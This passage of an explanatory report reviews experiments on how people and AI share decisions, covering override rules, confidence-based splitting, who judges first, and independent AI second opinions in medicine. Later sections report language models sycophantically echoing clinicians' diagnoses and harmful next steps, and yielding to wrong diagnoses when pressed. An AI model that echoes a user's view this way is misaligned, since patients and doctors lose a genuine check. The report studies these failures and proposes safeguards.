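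Letting a human make the final decision did less harm in a field experiment at a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to predict whether personal loans would default, with 73% accuracy on test data. Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans as investments, saw the AI's risk rating and then gave a final recommendation. The design is closer to advice than to a pure override, since the bankers judged first and never saw the AI's own recommendation, but it does compare a human's final decision directly with the AI alone.

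The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time, so they did use their authority. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, the estimate is imprecise. The published figures imply an interval of roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

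Yang and colleagues then gave advice on ten of the loans to 130 customers, who had real money to invest. Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The rate was about as high when the researchers attributed the advice to a banker without mentioning the AI. Customers evidently responded to the banker's involvement, not to a belief that bankers and AI make a strong team. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason.

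Seven of the ten recommendations were right, and customers were better off for following more of them. But a banker's name would presumably have made bad advice more persuasive too. When an organisation advises customers, giving an employee the final say therefore affects reliance twice, first when the employee accepts or rejects the AI's answer and again when the customer accepts or rejects the employee's.

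### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

In the radiology experiment, the best arrangement sent most cases to either the radiologist or the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested that idea with people who checked whether statements were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had to make sure that these probabilities were calibrated, meaning that statements rated 90% likely to be true are true 90% of the time.

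Their method compares the AI's accuracy with that of people who see its prediction, at each level of the AI's confidence. If the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that same probability. The AI should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is the smaller number, because people make the result worse there, and a person should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is larger.

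In the first stage, people who saw a very confident AI did worse than if they had simply followed it. When the AI was uncertain, people did better than it did. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was very confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability. A second stage tested this policy against four others, and the method predicted the accuracy of all five to within 1.6 percentage points. Predicting new results is a much stronger test of the method than fitting a model to data already collected.

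Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people worked better than full automation. Showing people the AI's probability on their cases made no measurable difference, because the probability carries little information when the AI is unsure. When people decided every case, showing the probability did help, and a three-level signal ("likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true") worked about as well as the exact figure. Together with the radiology result, this suggests that an organisation that can automate confident cases gains little from also offering advice on the others.

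Agarwal and colleagues found that people relied too little on the AI because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. The radiology study instead attributed the problem to people giving too little weight to the AI's predictions. The difference matters for training, since praising the AI will do little for people who are overconfident. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after each statement, but a few dozen rounds of this feedback were not enough to correct their overconfidence.

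The right split changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, so on this task accuracy alone no longer gives much reason to keep people involved. The estimate combines the old measurements of *V*(*x*) with the new model's probabilities, so it required no new experiment, but it assumes that people react to a stated probability in the same way whichever model produced it.

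Under confidence splitting, people never see the AI's confident errors, so they cannot correct them, however skilled they are. If an AI decides 600 of 1,000 cases and is right on 97% of them, 18 wrong decisions take effect. That may be acceptable, but the organisation can know this only if the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy on the organisation's own cases. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a model update can make the stated confidence unreliable without any visible sign. The cases left for people are also harder than their previous mix, so their accuracy on them will probably be lower than their overall average.

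Work can be divided by type of subtask as well as by confidence. Only three experiments in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was also associated with better results. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gain.

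### Leaving the choice to the person

An organisation could also let each employee decide which cases to hand to the AI. That works only if people judge the AI separately on each kind of task. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether they do. Its 611 participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops needed, and earned more for more accurate predictions. They received a useful rule for one crop and had to work out the other for themselves. Before starting, they saw the AI's record on each crop. After making a prediction, they could submit it or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer.

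Where the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, its average error was about 2.5 units, while people's was 8 to 9 on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. Almost everyone would have earned more by delegating every prediction, but people delegated only about half of the easy ones and about three quarters of the hard ones.

The AI's errors on one crop also affected how often people delegated the other. When the AI performed badly on the hard crop, delegation of the easy crop fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another, although the AI was just as good at the easy crop as before. Errors on the easy crop had less consistent effects. When the AI made small, steady errors on it, delegation of the hard crop rose from 71% to 82%, perhaps because the contrast made the AI's skill on the hard crop more noticeable. When the AI made occasional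 large errors, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, which could be due to chance.

Both tasks involved watering crops, and people may be better at separating tasks that look less alike. Even so, Erlei and colleagues give organisations a reason to decide which tasks the AI handles by measuring its accuracy on each one, instead of relying on users' impressions. Otherwise, people who see an AI fail on rare diseases may also stop using it for common ones, where it could have helped.

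People may also refuse to hand over a decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a November 2026 study, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues asked 121 people to read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then said which chatbot, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act for them. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting.

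The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both questions used the same six tasks, including answering an apology, screening job candidates and moderating content. The drafting questions used different situations, which may partly explain the increase from 12% to 27%. In the question about acting, refusals were about as common for personal matters (37%) as for decisions affecting other people (40%).

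People also wanted different things from a chatbot depending on its role. When choosing a chatbot to ask for advice, they most often picked one that argued from their own values for the option those values seemed to oppose. They no longer preferred it when choosing a chatbot to handle new tasks for them.

All the tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure how well the chatbots would have done them, so some refusals may have been wise. When people chose whether to let a chatbot act, they were willing to in 62% of cases, after seeing only eight of its replies, none about the task.

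## Choosing who judges first

When a person makes the final decision with an AI's advice, the organisation still has to choose who judges first. In a human-first arrangement, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's output. In an AI-first arrangement, the person sees the output together with the case. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the human-first arrangement works, and in some of them it lowered accuracy, although it is easy to introduce and might be expected to reduce overreliance.

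### Why the order could matter

A doctor who reads an AI's finding of "no clot" before studying a scan starts with that answer as an anchor, and may look for signs that the scan is normal and stop after finding some. Stopping there is overreliance if the AI is wrong.

A doctor who has already recorded "clot" may be reluctant to change the diagnosis. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) links the difficulty of reversing a decision to sunk costs (reluctance to abandon work already done) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief). It also cites research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the result. Reopening a finished analysis also takes effort. If the AI is right and the doctor still keeps a different diagnosis, the doctor has relied on the AI too little, which is called underreliance.

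Judging first therefore replaces one anchor with another. Whether that helps depends on how often each side is right. Suppose that, compared with AI-first, a human-first arrangement lowers overreliance by *a* percentage points and raises underreliance by *b* points. On a yes-or-no question, with an AI of accuracy *p*, final accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

As with overrides, the change helps only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold is about 2.3 for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time.

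Judging first also can't protect people from an AI's error when they would have been wrong on their own. In the 100 cases used earlier to compare advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, the AI was wrong on 23, and the person working alone got 13 of those right. On the other 10, a person who judged first would record a wrong answer and, if the question was yes-or-no, see the AI give the same answer.

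### Whether judging first stops people accepting wrong answers

The hope that having people judge before they see the AI's advice would help comes partly from cognitive forcing in medicine. A checklist or diagnostic time-out can interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision, so that a person has to analyse the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI.

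The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no AI help, and some immediately saw an AI's suggestion and explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

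The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. That comparison pools three designs, only one of which required people to answer first. Fogliato and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that people who chose first relied less on wrong advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

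Two experiments on criminal justice found little or no benefit from having people judge first. In 2021 Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton asked online workers to predict whether 40 offenders would be rearrested within three years. According to Berger and colleagues, who reused the data, participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and saw a statistical tool's predictions for the rest. One group saw each prediction with the offender's profile, while the other made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. Fogliato and colleagues detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance. In a 2019 experiment on pretrial risk by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who judged first made the most accurate predictions, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal.

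In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases, and an invented AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. On the third case, the rating was deliberately wrong and contradicted the statements. The AI-first group confirmed or changed the rating and then gave their own judgment, while the human-first group did these steps in the opposite order. On the third case, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group.

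The human-first group gave their initial judgments before seeing the AI's rating, so those judgments can't show whether judging first protects people once they see a wrong rating. When the group saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the AI-first group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Few people accepted the wrong rating outright (10 of 74 in the human-first group and 15 of 76 in the AI-first group), but 32 and 35 people respectively chose a "medium" option. The AI had probably moved many of them halfway towards its rating, and a count of accepted errors would miss them.

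A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements gave a similar result. In the human-first group, 21.1% accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings, compared with 24.2% of the AI-first group. About 30% of each group got all three of those cases right with the AI's rating on screen. So people formed better judgments without the wrong advice, then lost that advantage when allowed to revise. That is a reason to keep the first answer and let someone else settle any disagreement, as Agudo and colleagues recommend and as the hybrid confirmation tree does.

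*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) reported that making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer increased overreliance. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the responses of 298, who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They fixed the AI's answers in advance and made four of them wrong. The AI's answer appeared immediately for 152 participants, while the other 146 chose first.

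Judging first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 1.6 (log-odds coefficient 0.46, *p* = 0.001). For example, if the AI-first group had accepted half of the wrong answers, the human-first group would have accepted about 61%. Showing an explanation did not significantly change overreliance. Participants who judged first were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's.

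Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a choice were more open to the AI's answer. But in their previous paper, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it when the AI disagreed. That paper analysed 283 people who all judged first, some of them from the same experiment as the later paper.

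In the 2025 analysis, committing first also did little to help people tell good advice from bad. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. That gives a discrimination score, *d′*, of about 0.36, close to the 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' data.

Another possible explanation for the increase is that some people made the AI's mistake before seeing its answer, which also counts as overreliance here. With only four wrong cases, the result could depend heavily on whether those students misled people as well as the AI. Someone who picked the wrong outcome and then saw the AI pick it too would have little reason to look again. In the 2025 data, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87%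 of those tested missed it. The AI had agreed with the person's first choice in all of those trials.

This cannot fully explain the result, because people in the AI-first group faced the same four students and could make the same mistakes. A breakdown of first answers on those four cases would show how much it matters. The scenario was also imaginary, with no reward for accuracy. For now, the experiment is good evidence that judging first does not reliably prevent overreliance, and weaker evidence that judging first generally increases it.

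### What judging first costs

The clearest sign of underreliance comes from a study of professionals. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output immediately, and the other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it.

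The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI initially disagreed. The AI alone was 94% accurate, measured against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The AI-first group was 91% accurate and the human-first group 90%, a difference too small to be reliable with so few participants. The AI-first group agreed with the AI more often, but it followed the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

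The 60% cut-off offers a neat test of anchoring. The AI was almost equally confident in findings just below and just above it, so a jump at the line comes mainly from the flag itself. The figures show how often each group marked a finding as present:

| Order | AI confidence 55–59%, no flag | AI confidence 60–65%, flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 20% | 48% |
| Human-first | 25% | 40% |

The jump was 28 points when radiologists saw the flag from the start and 15 points when they saw it afterwards. Most of the anchoring concerned minor findings. Among flagged findings that needed urgent care, the AI-first group marked 67% as present and the human-first group marked 65%, perhaps because radiologists look harder when an animal's life is at stake. Fogliato and colleagues ran the comparison of urgent findings after seeing their main results, so it needs confirming.

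For the findings on which radiologists were expected to disagree least, the data also allow a rough estimate of both kinds of error. The AI-first group accepted 38% of wrong AI answers and rejected 4% of right ones. The human-first group accepted 34% and rejected 6%. Judging first lowered overreliance by 4 points and raised underreliance by 2, which improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the formula implies that judging first lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points. The margins of error are wide, so these numbers are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

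Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the human-first radiologists found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and were much less likely to feel that it saved time. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion after disagreeing with the AI. When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the human-first group wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the AI-first group. A few radiologists made many of these requests, but the pattern is consistent with people giving less weight to the AI's disagreement once they have committed to an answer.

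*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger loss of accuracy in two experiments with doctors. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist used both orders, and half of the scans in each order came with a heat map highlighting the parts most relevant to the AI's answer. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Each of these doctors used only one order. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

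| Readers | Alone | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less expert, no heat map | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more expert, no heat map | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans, less expert, with heat map | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans, more expert, with heat map | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices, no explanation | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, experts, no explanation | 66% | 68% | 82% |

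AI-first was significantly more accurate across all the knee scans, but the advantage comes from the cases with heat maps, which seem to have misled radiologists who had already given an answer. Without heat maps, the order made little difference. With so few radiologists, none of the comparisons between individual arrangements was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence about combining order with explanations than about order alone.

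The ECG result is much stronger. AI-first readers beat human-first readers by 20 points among novices and 14 among experts, and they also beat the AI. To score that high, they must have corrected at least 40% of the AI's wrong answers, even if they accepted all its right ones, so they were not just copying it. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who commit first cling to their diagnosis, while those who see the AI's answer first can treat it as a first impression and analyse it more carefully. They did not test either idea. The two groups contained different doctors, and only the human-first group gave unaided diagnoses, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in skill that random assignment failed to remove.

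### Anchoring under time pressure

Hospital staff often work faster than participants in an experiment, and haste could increase the influence of an AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

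The researchers modelled each AI-assisted estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the expert's estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had originally been on the correct side of a threshold for DNA sequencing moved to the wrong side along with the AI. The countdown did not make this more common, but it made the mistakes worse. In those cases, the average error rose from about 19 percentage points to 28. (The 7% is a share of all estimates, so it isn't comparable with an overreliance rate.)

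Both results probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts and the AI looked at the same tissue, so their estimates would often be close even if the experts ignored the AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how much the experts would have changed their estimates anyway. Rushed estimates are also less consistent, and that alone can reduce the weight of the expert's earlier estimate in a statistical model.

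Seeing the AI's estimate still helped on average. Under the countdown, the typical error was 15.3 points without AI and 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues did not vary the order within a case, so their experiment cannot show that a rushed pathologist would do better by judging first. The pathologist's own ten-second estimate might also be a poor anchor.

### Why the experiments disagree

The findings conflict partly because researchers scored different things. In the dog X-ray experiment, having people judge first made them accept fewer wrong answers but did not improve their accuracy. A researcher who scored only the cases where the AI was wrong would prefer human-first, while one who scored every case would probably choose AI-first. Buçinca and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when the AI is wrong, and Cabitza and colleagues in total accuracy, so their results can both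 be right. This difference in measures cannot explain why Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance where Buçinca and colleagues found less.

The difference in accuracy between the AI and the person explains a little more. ECG novices were 25 points less accurate than the AI and gained most from seeing its answer first. On knee scans, where the AI was about as accurate as the radiologists, the order hardly mattered unless the radiologists also saw heat maps. However, ECG experts were only 4 points less accurate than the AI, which seems too little to explain a 14-point advantage.

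Expertise may affect how firmly people hold to a first answer. The veterinary radiologists revised 5% of the answers that the AI disagreed with, while the lay people in the student experiment revised about 35%. Expertise is only one possible reason for this gap, because the tasks were very different, but the more experienced pathologists also relied less on AI. If expertise is the reason, judging first will create more underreliance among specialists than among lay people. Knowing people's expertise would still not be enough to predict whether judging first raises or lowers overreliance, since the experiments with lay people found decreases, increases and no clear change.

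How the researchers planted the errors also matters. In the criminal cases, the AI's wrong rating contradicted the witness statements so plainly that few people accepted it in either order, so judging first could prevent few mistakes. The wrong answers in the student experiment were probably harder to recognise, because the researchers picked the cases at random and gave no feedback. Judging first should help most with errors that people would catch when working alone but overlook once they have seen the AI's answer. None of these experiments varied both the order and the kind of error, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

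The number of possible answers could also matter. In the meal experiment, people chose from about ten ingredients to remove and about ten replacements, so a person and the AI would rarely make the same mistake. On a yes-or-no question, if both are wrong, they must have given the same answer. This difference could explain why judging first protected people less in the student experiment, but it doesn't explain why overreliance increased.

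### When each order is the better choice

AI-first is the better choice when the AI is clearly more accurate than the people using it and they would otherwise discard its corrections. The ECG novices are the best example. But if accuracy is the only concern and people add nothing to the AI's answer, letting the AI decide alone may be better still. AI-first also suits work where a wrong answer does little harm and people would resent having to judge first. Staff who find a first judgment pointless may enter whatever is quickest, which anchors them to an answer they haven't thought through.

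Having the person judge first makes more sense when they are about as accurate as the AI and tend to make different mistakes. The criminal-case experiment suggests that this works best if someone else settles any disagreement. A recorded first reading may also matter to jurors if a case goes wrong. Without a second person to settle disagreements, the benefit is much less certain, and an organisation should not count on the first judgment to protect against AI errors.

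An organisation can use both orders. Fogliato et al. and Spillner et al. each suggest choosing the order by the AI's confidence, with people judging first when the AI is unsure. The formula supports this if the AI's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, because *p* is then lower in those cases. At the ratio found in the dog X-rays, people would judge first when the AI's confidence was below about 67%. But staff would soon learn that being asked to judge first means the AI is unsure, and they might then discount its answer even more. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

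Even an organisation that prefers AI-first has a reason to have people judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. Without such a sample, it has no record of what people would have decided on their own, so it can't tell whether the AI caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Cabitza and colleagues found AI-first more accurate but still recommend human-first at the start of a project and at regular intervals afterwards, to check for automation bias and loss of skill. Spillner and colleagues also recommend using human-first to learn how people's judgments complement the AI's, and suggest that AI-first may suit later everyday use. The sample has to include cases where the AI is wrong. Its results show how people perform when they judge first, and they may perform differently when they see the AI's answer first.

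## Keeping the AI's second opinion independent of the person's answer

A person who answers before consulting the AI avoids being influenced by it, but may then influence the AI by sharing that answer. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis might paste it into a chatbot along with the case and ask for a second opinion. A language model bases its reply on everything in its input, so the diagnosis can shape the reply as much as the symptoms do. If the model repeats the diagnosis, the doctor may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

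When an AI copies some of a person's answers, it can correct fewer of their mistakes, and its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the 100 cases used earlier to compare advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, the person was wrong on 31, and the AI, working separately, was right on 21 of those. If the questions were yes-or-no, the two agreed on 66 cases, and the shared answer was right 85% of the time. If the AI instead saw the person's answers and adopted them in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, it could correct only 10 or 11 mistakes. The two would then agree on 83 cases, but the shared answer would be right only 75% of the time.

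### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

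The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where they differed. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the human-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google or PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise them.

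| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first, with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Both groups scored significantly higher with the AI than physicians did with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference under about 10 points. The AI alone also did not score significantly differently from the physicians who used it, though its score comes from just 30 responses.

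The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. In the human-first group, consulting the AI improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12 (8%).

The 8.9-point advantage is less certain than its interval suggests, because it was a secondary outcome and the test treated cases as independent even though each physician contributed several. The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case again. The physicians also worked from written summaries, without having to question or examine patients, and the model was already old when the trial appeared.

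The AI-first advantage has two plausible explanations. Physicians may have made better use of a strong analysis when they saw it early, or the AI may have produced a less useful analysis after being given theirs. The trial cannot separate these explanations because changing the order changed both when physicians saw the AI's analysis and whether the AI was given theirs first.

### How much of the second opinion was an echo

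The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's "independent" analyses seemed to follow the physicians' answers. To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 analyses each from the human-first and AI-first groups, all on the same two cases, and compared them with answers that human-first physicians had given before consulting the AI. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the human-first sample and 3% of the AI-first sample, where the AI had not seen those answers. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of the human-first sample and 24% of the AI-first sample.

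The team chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and it covers only two cases, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The prompt explicitly instructed the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but this evidently failed, presumably because the physician's answers were already in the text the model was working from.

A larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), found the same effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o physicians' answers from the trial. The share of its responses that included at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without the answers to 79.4% with them.

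Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when the answer is bad, since copying a good one does no direct harm. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the input included an expert's list containing the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when working alone. When the input included a list without the correct diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

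The gain is less useful than it looks, because a doctor who already has the right diagnosis on the list learns little when the AI repeats it. Doctors need the AI most when they have missed the diagnosis, and in those cases seeing the list made most of the models worse. The flawed inputs also included bad next steps, which clinicians had rated for potential harm. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Both percentages would be lower for a single run.

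### Agreement under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy also affects models that have already given their own answer.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told each model that other people favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, without adding medical evidence. Every model was less accurate, by 4.6 to 38.2 points, when the opinion came from "experienced clinicians" than when it came from medically untrained neighbours. With GPT-5-mini, the clinicians' opinion turned a right answer into a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases, compared with 1.4% for the neighbours' opinion. Most of the new answers were the disease the clinicians had suggested. The four models built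 for medicine were generally more affected than the three general ones, though all seven were fairly small or ran with little reasoning. A hospital that asks a model for a second opinion is in the riskier position, because the first opinion comes from a clinician.

A model that never gives way is no better. Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right:

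| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | about 26% | about 6% |

GPT-4o's agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the doctor is right. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Its *d′*, the measure used earlier for how well people separate right advice from wrong, fell from about 1.2 without reasoning to about 0.9 with it. The two columns come from different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that reasoning made the model better at telling good arguments from bad.

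### Evidence that models discount human advice

Some experiments have found the opposite bias. In *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), a ChatGPT-4 agent combined two numerical predictions into one after seeing how accurate each source had been in the previous round. Labelling a source as human lowered its weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with an unidentified source, and by about 2.5 points when a less accurate human came second. Labelling a source as a machine-learning model made no significant difference. The agent's reported trust scores did not match the weights it used. The paper also concludes that the agent penalised human errors more than the algorithm's, but its regression shows nearly equal penalties.

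Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a larger effect in eight models from 2024. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. Yet when they saw ten past predictions from each and had to bet on one, they favoured the algorithm, often even when the human had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, picked the better predictor much more reliably in a January 2026 rerun. Their remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), while their stated trust had shifted towards algorithms. By contrast, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, a 2026 paper, varied whether earlier answers came from friends, experts or other language models, and concludes in its title that human experts matter more than other LLMs.

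Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Feng's agent and Bo's models weighed two outside sources with known records, whereas the diagnostic models gave their own opinion after seeing a clinician's answer. For second opinions, echoing the person's answer is the larger danger, since a shift of 1 or 2 points in weight is much smaller than the overlap that Everett and colleagues found. The discounting matters more if an organisation asks a language model to settle a disagreement between a person and an AI.

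### How to keep the two answers separate

The remedy is to generate the AI's judgment without the person's answer, store both, and only then compare them:

1. Give the AI the findings and a neutral question in a new session. Leave out the person's diagnosis, and any earlier conversation that mentions it.
2. Have the person record an answer without seeing the AI's.
3. Save both answers before showing either one to the other side.
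4. Compare them under a rule chosen in advance, such as sending every disagreement to a colleague.
5. Allow discussion with the AI afterwards if it is useful, but do not count any later agreement as a second opinion.

The first step is hard because a question can reveal the person's answer. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' replies to patients' real questions. When a question assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the models addressed that possibility without first asking about the wider symptoms. Asking "Could this be anything other than a clot?" also reveals the suspected diagnosis. A doctor's notes may emphasise whatever fits the suspected disease, so the AI should get original test results and images where possible.

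*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes model independence, where the reviewer is a different model, from context independence, where the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the work. Switching to another company's model provides only the first. If that model receives the doctor's diagnosis, it may still echo the doctor.

The best test of keeping a second opinion independent used pairs of models, with no people involved. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had one model review another's answers to maths, general knowledge, coding and reasoning questions, across 48 pairs. When the first model was wrong on a question the reviewer could answer correctly alone, the reviewer still gave the right answer after reading the wrong one only 40% of the time if it was the stronger model, and 17% if it was the weaker. Reviewers shown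 their own answers kept over 90% of the right ones, so the loss came mainly from seeing the other model's answer.

Zhang and Shrestha also told the reviewer to commit to its own answer first, but the other answer was already in its input. On four pairings, when only the reviewer had the right answer, it kept that answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the ordinary prompt. Everett's prompt has the same weakness, which is why the procedure needs a separate session.

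When both models answered separately and a small statistical program chose between them, accuracy was 2.7 to 4.2 points higher than with review, but the program had been trained on questions with known answers. A simpler rule that always took the answer with the higher average word probability was less accurate than the stronger model alone. Keeping the answers separate preserves useful disagreements, but someone has to resolve them well, as the tiebreaker does in the hybrid confirmation tree.

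The evidence from doctors is less direct. Everett and colleagues showed that an AI's list overlaps far less with a physician's when the AI hasn't seen the physician's list, and Lopez and colleagues showed that hiding a flawed list from the AI usually preserves accuracy. Neither study compared the final decisions of doctors whose initial answers the AI had seen with those of doctors whose answers it hadn't. An experiment in which all the doctors answered first and the AI saw only half of their answers would show how much patients gain from a separate second opinion.

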